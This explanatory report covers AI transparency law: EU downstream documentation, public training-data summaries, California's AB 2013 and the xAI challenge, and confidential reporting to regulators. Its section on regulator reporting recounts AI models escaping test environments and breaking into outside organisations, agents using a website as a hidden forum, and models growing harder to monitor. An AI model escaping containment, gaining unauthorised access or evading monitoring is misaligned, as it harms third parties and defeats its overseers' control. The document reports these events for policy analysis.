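A public body could easily find out a model's name and how to obtain it, but would have had more trouble learning what the model was suitable for. For 38 of the 39 models, the developer didn't describe the types of AI system that others could build the model into, as Annex XII requires. Only seven models had full documentation of how the developer had selected and prepared the data, and 15 had no information on steps against bias.

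The matrix shows how much a buyer can learn before contacting anyone, but its gaps don't show that developers are breaking the law. The team examined only public information, and a developer may give the Annex XII items to downstream companies in confidence. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, date from 2024, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply. Others may qualify for the open-source exemption. Some of the questions also cover matters, such as energy use, that downstream developers have no right to know about.

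Signing the Code seems to have made little difference to this. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 points and the others 26.3, which Dalerci and colleagues call a marginal difference. Even that small lead disappears on closer inspection, because signatories received two points simply for having signed:

27.6 − 2 = 25.6

Signatories scored slightly lower than non-signatories on the 20 questions about documentation. They did better on use and deployment but worse on training data, computing and energy. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored above average in the 2025 Index, though IBM accounted for much of their lead. The Code was not mainly about public disclosure, so neither comparison can show whether signatories give better answers in private.

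The scores involve a good deal of judgement. An AI agent that repeated the scoring disagreed with the human scorers on 27.4 per cent of the answers (about 224 of 819), and a team member then reviewed those cases. The team also marked two questions generously, so nearly every model did well on them. MÖVE says two people scored independently, but a companion paper, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), says one researcher did most of the scoring and a second scored a subset. The large differences between subjects would remain even if a fair number of scores were wrong, but a one-point gap between two groups might not.

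There is less evidence from downstream companies. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) classifies the problems that software developers have when they reuse trained models, and lists 115 under information and documentation. These include 61 requests for practical guidance, such as how to use a feature with a customised model, 26 problems with missing or unclear documentation, and 18 concerning other material, including the original training settings. Much of this is everyday engineering help, which Annex XII covers only in general terms.

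*TechOps* (2025) proposes templates for the documents that the AI Act requires and reports feedback from practitioners who tried them. Many of those without legal training hadn't known about the documentation duties. Companies were struggling to meet the requirements, and users complained that commercial compliance tools were too expensive for small firms. The group was small and had agreed to test a documentation tool, so its responses don't show how common these problems are. Both studies appeared too early to show how developers respond to requests under the Code.

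### Bargaining power, secrecy and vague answers

Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Code leaves the Act's information gaps largely open, because the Form gives downstream developers little beyond the legal minimum. They would like firms to see more of what the authorities can see, and think contracts could get them some of it. Schnurr, by contrast, worries that if suppliers think the duties are uncertain or excessive, they may refuse to let anyone use their models in high-risk products, depriving people of useful tools in fields such as medicine.

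Each position suits the organisations behind it. A bank that builds recruitment tools would gain from more disclosure, and some of the companies that supported Schnurr's series would have to provide it. Both positions could be right about different information. A developer would give away little by telling the screening firm how accurately its model reads Polish, but it might well withdraw from the market rather than disclose its training methods to thousands of customers.

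Contracts are less useful to small firms, which have little bargaining power. Model terms from the AI Office would give these firms something to cite in negotiations, but the terms are voluntary, so a developer could still decline them.

Schnurr suggests using a trusted third party for sensitive information, which could report only its conclusion to the firm. For instance, an auditor might confirm that a developer had tested for bias against older applicants and describe how thorough the testing was, without revealing the test material. The parties could arrange this by contract today, but Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for sending the information to a regulator instead.

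Vague answers may be the hardest problem. Annex XII requires information on the type and provenance of the training data and the methods of curation, but doesn't specify how much detail to give. A developer might answer "public web pages and licensed data, filtered for quality", which covers all three but gives the screening firm almost no useful information. The firm could then ask a question with a short factual answer, such as what percentage of the text was in Polish. If the developer refused to give even a range, the firm would have to rely on its own tests. If the model read 180 of 200 Polish CVs correctly, the firm could estimate its accuracy at 90 per cent, give or take about four points. The firm would then know roughly how often the model failed, but not whether the training data or the firm's own instructions were the cause.

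## Public summaries of training data

A novelist who suspects that a model was trained on her books can't request the private documentation that the screening firm can. But Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model, open or closed, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. According to the European Commission, this summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to exercise their rights. The Act's preamble says the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and people have argued ever since about whether a broad summary is enough for that purpose.

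### The template, part by part

Developers must fill in a six-page form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). It has a section of general information, a list of data sources in six parts, and a section on data processing.

| Part | What the developer states | What the novelist could learn |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Its name and contact details, the models covered, the types of data and their approximate size | Whom to write to |
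| Public datasets | The main public datasets it used | Whether it used a collection known to contain her books |
| Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rights holders, and other private datasets that are publicly known | Little about datasets unknown to outsiders |
| Scraped websites | Its crawlers, when it collected the data, and the domains that supplied the most content | Whether a site carrying her work was a large source |
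| User data | Whether it trained on data from users of its products | Whether her own chats might be included |
| Synthetic data | Which other AI models generated training data | Which other models to ask about |
| Other sources | Anything that doesn't fit above | It depends on the answer |
| Data processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Whether opting out would have had any effect |

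Rights holders' opt-outs matter because EU copyright law generally lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not reserved that use.

Developers give the size of their training data only in broad bands. Maynard, who maintains a dataset of published summaries, converts the bands to ranks from 1 to 3 so that he can at least sort the models by data size.

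The list of scraped websites is more specific. A developer must name the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized developers must name the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A large developer that had scraped two million domains would therefore list 200,000 of them, while a small one would list 1,000. A pirate site that carried the novel and ranked 300,000th would appear on neither list, and neither list would show which pages the developer took. Still, the MLex article *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported confusion about the scope of this item.

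### Deadlines, updates and checks

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply to new models. The deadline for older models is August 2027, the same as for downstream documentation. According to an article on Mondaq, a developer that trains a model further after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

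The AI Office, whose enforcement powers began in August 2026, can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but under recital 108 of the AI Act it will not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance. A novelist who found a suspicious dataset in a summary would have to pursue the matter herself.

### The first five summaries

Large developers were slow to use the template. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the European think tank Open Future quotes everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral 3 Large. Each passage is one to three sentences long. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice. Open Future suspected that each was waiting for someone else to go first.

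Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not carry its title. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral had not replied.

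The assessment comes from Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, with funding from Mozilla, whose head of AI policy is one of the three authors. It breaks a summary down into 242 checks, with separate checks for the developer's name and contact details, for example. Of the 242, 46 cover scraped data and 14 cover user data.

Each check is scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is multiplied by a weight for the check's importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which is meant to show whether people could act on the information.

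| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant material |
| Bielik v3 11B, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Sends readers to other documents for details |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company itself |
| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | Synthetic data in the wrong field; hard to save a copy |
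| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Missing sections and answers that don't fit the questions |

Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The company never called the document a public summary, so the low grade may be for something it didn't intend as one. Blankvoort and colleagues asked the other four developers to discuss their results. Only the Apertus team responded, and it accepted the criticisms.

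The screening firm would find Bielik's summary the most interesting, because SpeakLeash used an optional field to describe Polish legal and administrative material and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. But Bielik is a fine-tuned Mistral model, so the firm would also need Mistral's account of the original training data.

Like scores in the Index, the grades don't show whether a developer's answers are true. High grades are also easier to earn for a developer with simple data. Bria scored 100 per cent for transparency in six of the eight parts, largely because it trained only on licensed data and had little else to describe.

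The overall percentages need some caution too. Blankvoort and colleagues describe them as averages of the scores for the separate parts, but the published figures don't match. For SmolLM3's usefulness, the five parts that applied give:

(58.00 + 90.91 + 100 + 0 + 100) ÷ 5 ≈ 69.8%

The published figure is 86.0. The same calculation gives Bielik about 83 per cent instead of 71, which would reverse the order of the two. Apertus comes first and Phi-4 last either way.

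### Thirty-nine summaries by August

Many more developers published summaries as enforcement approached. In the summer of 2026 Maynard counted summaries for eleven models from seven developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found 39 summaries, including some from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and evaluated 38 of them. The average grade was about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

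The summaries were hard to find. The Lab came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, on separate pages, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. It also wasn't always clear which models a summary covered. Google used one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often showed important differences between models in the same family.

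The gaps in content matter more to the novelist. According to the Lab, no developer named the websites it had crawled, although the template requires this. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. Each version covers a different period, so she couldn't check whether the one a developer used contained her work. Some developers, including Mistral, also failed to identify their crawlers, and website owners need that information to block them.

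Other answers were too vague to check. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used that method on the model in question. xAI's section on illegal content didn't mention removing images of child sexual abuse. Few developers explained how they respond when people exercise their rights, or when someone forces a public dataset offline.

Maynard found similar problems when he compared the answers. Google answered only three of the six questions about data sources, and its blanks meant "not stated" rather than "no". Microsoft answered some yes-or-no questions with prose.

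A grade of C doesn't prove that a developer broke the law. The Lab's framework counts optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who go beyond the legal minimum, so a summary that met only that minimum would lose marks. A missing list of websites is much stronger evidence of a breach than the grade.

The count of about 20 missing summaries also depends on a judgement about which models need their own. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab acknowledges that the law may not require a second summary if Sol was built on Luna and didn't differ greatly from it. Among Chinese developers, the Lab found a summary only from MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models.

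The Lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later raised the count of summaries to 80. It cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating whether the summaries comply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's first formal requests to developers, in August 2026, also covered copyright.

### California's AB 2013

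California's training-data law, AB 2013, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no general exemption for small companies or open models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts some systems for security, aviation and defence.

| | EU summary | California summary |
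|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Those who build or substantially modify a generative AI system available to Californians |
| Format | The Commission's template | Twelve topics, with no standard form |
| Where the data came from | Named public datasets and the most-scraped domains | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Copyright | Licences and respect for opt-outs | Whether the datasets contain protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
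| Personal data | Whether the developer used data from its own users | Whether the datasets contain personal information |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | Probably up to $2,500 per violation |

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, expect the state's attorney general to enforce the act through California's Unfair Competition Law, which sets the penalty shown in the table. A private citizen could sue under that law only after losing money because of the failure to disclose, and couldn't collect the penalty.

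Developers have complied mostly in general terms. In its disclosure, OpenAI groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018. Orr (2026) complains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the disclosure doesn't explicitly tell copyright holders whether their work is included. xAI has published a broad list of sources, even though it is asking the courts to block the law.

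### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general in late December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property, that making it describe its data violates its freedom of speech, and that the law is too vague.

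In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on free speech or its other constitutional claims, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which heard the case on 18 November and hadn't published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so a loss for xAI wouldn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

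Much depends on how strictly the judges examine a law that compels speech. xAI wants the strictest test, which would require California to have a compelling reason and a rule closely tailored to it. Bernal used an intermediate test. California wants a more lenient test for factual statements about products, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports that position.

A broad ruling under the strictest test could endanger many other disclosure laws, including California's and New York's AI safety laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Campaigners quoted in the article think xAI will probably lose, but they oppose the company and some have filed arguments against it.

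xAI's argument about trade secrets looks weak so far. California says the company hasn't identified a single secret it would have to publish. xAI has also published an EU summary for its Grok 4.5 model, apparently without giving away anything it regards as a secret, although that summary leaves things out too. The argument about vagueness is harder to dismiss. The law lists twelve topics without saying how much detail each needs, and at the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The same vagueness allows developers to comply with a few general sentences.

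### How much detail is enough

Before the AI Act, training data was "one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets", according to Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024). A dispute followed over how much of it developers should disclose. In March 2025, large copyright holders complained that a draft of the Code of Practice gave them "no meaningful assistance" in enforcing their rights when developers' crawlers found their work (Fortune, 2025).

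Open Future's *Sufficiently detailed?* proposed a blueprint for these summaries in June 2024. The Commission later adopted the blueprint's categories of data source and its view that a summary should cover every stage of training. But it asked for broad ranges instead of the precise figures Open Future wanted on the size and composition of datasets, as Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* describes.

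Developers object that detailed summaries would help their rivals. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. Open Future believes that the large developers all train on much the same material, namely nearly everything publicly available. If so, complete summaries would list almost the same websites and reveal no meaningful secrets.

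Outsiders can't settle this yet, because developers left out the lists needed to test Open Future's prediction. But the two positions are partly compatible. The names of the websites may not be secret even if the proportions and the filtering are valuable, and the template's broad bands hide the proportions. Trade secrets are therefore a poor reason for omitting the websites altogether.

Orr thinks a longer list of contents would still be inadequate, because people also need to know why a developer chose its data. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these select pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that page selection can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. A developer could list thousands of Polish domains and still have collected little from each. The screening firm would learn more from a description of the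 selection rules, but would find it even harder to check than a list.

### Lawsuits, personal data and untraceable text

A developer that names its sources may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. California's penalty of $2,500 per violation is small by comparison, and Shen and colleagues warn that developers may rationally prefer it to the lawsuits. The EU's maximum fines are large enough to reverse that preference for many companies, if the AI Office is willing to impose them.

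The EU summaries are consistent with this worry. The AI Accountability Lab found that none mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Reddit, for instance, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary has no information about scraped domains. Companies that aren't being sued over their data also left out the domains, so there could be explanations other than fear of lawsuits.

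Disclosure may not bring authors any money. US courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work is lawful. If they find that a developer's use was lawful, a novelist who learns that her book was in the training data wouldn't be entitled to payment. In the EU, she could at least use the information to check whether a developer had ignored her opt-out.

A person may want to know whether a model was trained on her name or photograph, but a developer can't publish the records without exposing everyone else in them. Existing laws therefore require only general statements about personal data. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the template should at least link to the developer's explanation of its purposes and legal basis for using people's data, which EU privacy law already requires.

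Finding one work in a huge dataset is also difficult. A search for an exact sentence will miss a translation, a paraphrase or a copy with typing errors. Questioning the model isn't conclusive, because a model may have been trained on a book without being able to reproduce it. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which models reproduced passages that weren't in their training data, by joining fragments from elsewhere.

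Even a court can struggle to get a complete account of training data. In September 2026 a federal judge in California doubted Meta's claim that it had identified all the magazines used to train its AI. Meta had listed nine issues over 17 years, which the judge said "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

These difficulties don't justify leaving the template empty. A developer that kept the address of each page it scraped can count pages by domain without deciding whether two passages are the same. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small teams can complete the form, well-funded companies can too. Their argument is fair for most fields, though a company that has collected data since 2018 has more to reconstruct than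 one that trained only on licensed images.

### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues question whether laws like these can achieve their aims. They argue that such laws wrongly assume that the required information serves the stated purpose, that companies will provide it accurately, and that people will then act on it. Their argument deserves attention partly because the ten Stanford researchers include Bommasani and Klyman, who work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index and generally favour disclosure.

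The mismatch between purpose and information, which they call the specification gap, is easiest to see when each aim is set beside the least that a developer would have to disclose:

| Aim | Least disclosure needed | Do the EU or California summaries provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid products trained on personal data | A statement about personal data | Yes, in California |
| Find out whether a model trained on your book or name | A search of the training data that answers yes or no | No |
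| Check whether test questions were in the training data | The same kind of search | No |
| Judge whether the data represents a population | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
| Choose a product whose data workers received fair pay | Information about those workers | No |

Even a perfect EU summary would only name datasets and domains, so it could help the novelist investigate but couldn't answer their question. Data may be the wrong thing for the screening firm to examine. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can correct for unbalanced data during training, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model.

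American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, illustrate the second problem, the enforcement gap. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of the products it randomly sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Summaries of training data are harder to check than food labels, because outsiders have no test for a dataset comparable to a laboratory's measurement of the vitamins in a box of cereal.

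Experience in the EU since then suggests that companies are more likely to publish summaries when they can be fined for not doing so. The leading developers had a legal duty to publish but faced no threat of fines, and by January 2026 they had published none. Several had done so by the time the AI Office could fine them. Some of the increase must reflect new models, but Anthropic and Mistral, which had previously published nothing, both published separate summaries for several models within weeks of the deadline. So far, the threat of fines has increased the number of summaries more than their detail, and nobody outside the companies has verified the answers.

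The third problem, the impact gap, arises when accurate information changes nothing. Readers may not understand it. If every capable model was trained on most of the internet, buyers who object have no alternative. Companies can also respond in unhelpful ways. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, some food makers added it to more products because declaring it was safer than trying to keep it out. A developer could similarly make the true but useless statement that all its datasets may contain copyrighted and personal material.

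This part of the argument is still a prediction, since the evidence comes from food, home loans and privacy notices. Shen and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the EU's information will be useful enough. As a partial remedy, they suggest writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and charities who can interpret them for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab and Maynard already do this kind of interpretation. A buyer who would never read 39 summaries can look up a grade, and the AI Office can see which developers left the same field blank.

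Open Future sees a benefit in the summaries even if individuals cannot use them to enforce their rights. If the summaries showed that all the leading models depend on the same public material, lawmakers might focus less on tracing each work and more on how developers should pay to sustain those sources.

For the novelist, a search service would be more useful than a longer summary. She would submit her text and the developer would tell her whether it was in the training data, without publishing a list of everything else. No current law requires such a service. It would be costly to run and might reveal something about how the developer processes its data, and someone with access to the data would have to check that the developer was answering honestly.

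## What developers report to regulators

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand the records behind a developer's public statements and test the developer's models, but it must keep trade secrets confidential. California also collects confidential reports from developers, and New York is due to start doing so in January 2027.

### Why a regulator may see more than the public

The risks of copying and attack are much weaker reasons to withhold information from a regulator than from the public. A regulator that receives reports from several developers may notice a weakness they share. It can also fine a company for a false answer, which a reader of a system card can't do.

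The AI Act's main confidentiality rule, set out on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation". Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it.

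Article 78 of the Act limits what authorities may request to what is "strictly necessary". A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) misreads this as a limit on what they may disclose, and argues that the article favours companies, partly because a company often only has to assert that something is confidential. The concern about confidentiality claims was fair in 2025, but a regulation adopted in July 2026 partly addresses it. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and may assume that the documents contain no secrets if the company doesn't. It can also disclose a secret when there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a week to object. These rules cover only formal proceedings that could end in a fine, so they don't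 apply to the questions that developers answer beforehand.

EU case law offers another model. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) discusses *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone company had refused a contract to a customer in Austria because of an automated credit check, and the credit-scoring company said that explaining the result would reveal trade secrets. The court held that in such a dispute the credit-scoring company must show the information to a court or data-protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may learn. A rejected job applicant could find this procedure more useful than one in which an authority sees the information but shares none of it with her.

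### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office's powers over developers of general-purpose models run from questions to fines:

| Step | What the AI Office or the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand the developer's documentation and anything else needed to judge whether it complies | At any time, with stated reasons and a deadline |
| Evaluate the model | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do it | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
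| Order measures | Require the developer to comply, or to reduce a risk | For risks, after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Restrict the market | Limit sales of the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | For breaking the Act, or for obstructing one of the earlier steps |

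The steps don't have to happen in strict order. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Euractiv, the Commission would first send a second request, and could fine a company that still didn't reply. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds on first inspection that the developer has broken the Act.

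Evaluating the model is the AI Office's most intrusive way to check a developer's answers. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before starting an evaluation, and it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to source code, the model's weights and the machines the model runs on, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't watch the tests and prepare the model for the next ones.

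When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ties to developers, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can decide on its own initiative, by a simple majority, to send the AI Office an alert about a model, which allows the office to request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

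For companies above a certain size, the maximum fine depends on turnover:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to act, and each step in an investigation restarts that period.

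The AI Office also directly supervises AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. It also has inspection powers for these systems, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The Act gives it no equivalent right to inspect a developer's premises when it is investigating only the model.

### The first requests for information

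Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler thought they were less simple than the title suggests. His firm represents developers in the EU, which gives him first-hand knowledge of the requests but also an interest in developers taking them seriously.

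Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they secure their models, including against theft by people or by an AI, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

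Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier, informal questions.

Outsiders know about the questions mainly from Virkkunen's speeches and interviews. In October she said the security questions covered whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

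### AI agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised by Constantin, and had sent formal requests by 9 October, the date of dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Also on 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel about models that escape control and models that are becoming harder to monitor, according to its *AI scientific panel* page.

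The Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. OpenAI had already published some information about this in its system card for GPT-6 Astra.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter an investigation in October, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

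### Which incidents developers have to report

Developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without being asked, but it is hard to know what counts. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company, for example, might fit none of these.

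The Code of Practice is more specific. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to file a first report within two days of learning that a model has been involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but it did not report an incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent security researchers made that incident public in September, saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI answered that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. OpenAI also hadn't reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised forum.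 Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting its duty to report incidents narrowly.

OpenAI may have been entitled not to report the RubyGems incident, since it may not have been serious in the legal sense if OpenAI's account is right. But then whether the regulator hears about an event depends on the developer's own account of it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

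### California and New York

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked for an expert report. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the report, and its recommendations included protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events that occur after a model's release. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which is less strict than the bill he vetoed. New York passed its RAISE Act the same year and amended it in 2026 to resemble California's law.

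| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same large developers |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model at release | Similar documents |
| What they report in confidence | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Much the same |
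| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

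In the California framework, a developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, secures its weights and decides whether to release a model. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The confidential reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies, though readers may be able to guess which companies are involved because there are so few large developers.

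California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met any of these conditions. In that case, California would have had no right to a report, even though the EU's regulator received one under EU rules.

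The penalties also differ in scale. For a company with turnover of $500 million, a penalty of 3 per cent would be $15 million, compared with $1 million in California. A large developer could treat a single Californian penalty as a minor expense, though it might still worry about a public lawsuit by the attorney general.

Federal politicians have tried to override both state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. Uuk notes that Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That probably makes a simple ban on state rules harder to pass. A federal reporting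 standard would be less disruptive, because SB 53 allows California to accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. xAI's appeal against the state's training-data law may be a more immediate threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### The OECD's voluntary reports

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a reporting framework that grew out of a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries in 2023. Developers answer the same questionnaire on topics such as how they assess risks, protect their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The answers are public, unlike the reports to the AI Office.

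The first round, in 2025, produced reports from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies that rarely feature in other studies. The OECD's analysis found that most organisations combine several methods of assessing risk, and that few outside the largest technology companies had made much progress with labelling. The questionnaire is useful for learning what companies regard as normal practice, but less so for comparing them, because they answer in their own words and choose how much detail to give. No regulator enforces the questionnaire, so companies can reply in general terms to questions they dislike.

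### Does confidential reporting replace public disclosure?

Confidential reporting could give developers an excuse to publish less. A company that has given its documentation to the AI Office can tell journalists and customers that the authorities already have it. Under the Code of Practice, signatories give the AI Office a full safety report on each of their most capable models, but they promise to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Partnership on AI found that developers increasingly share information privately, which is consistent with a shift from public to confidential reporting but doesn't establish its cause.

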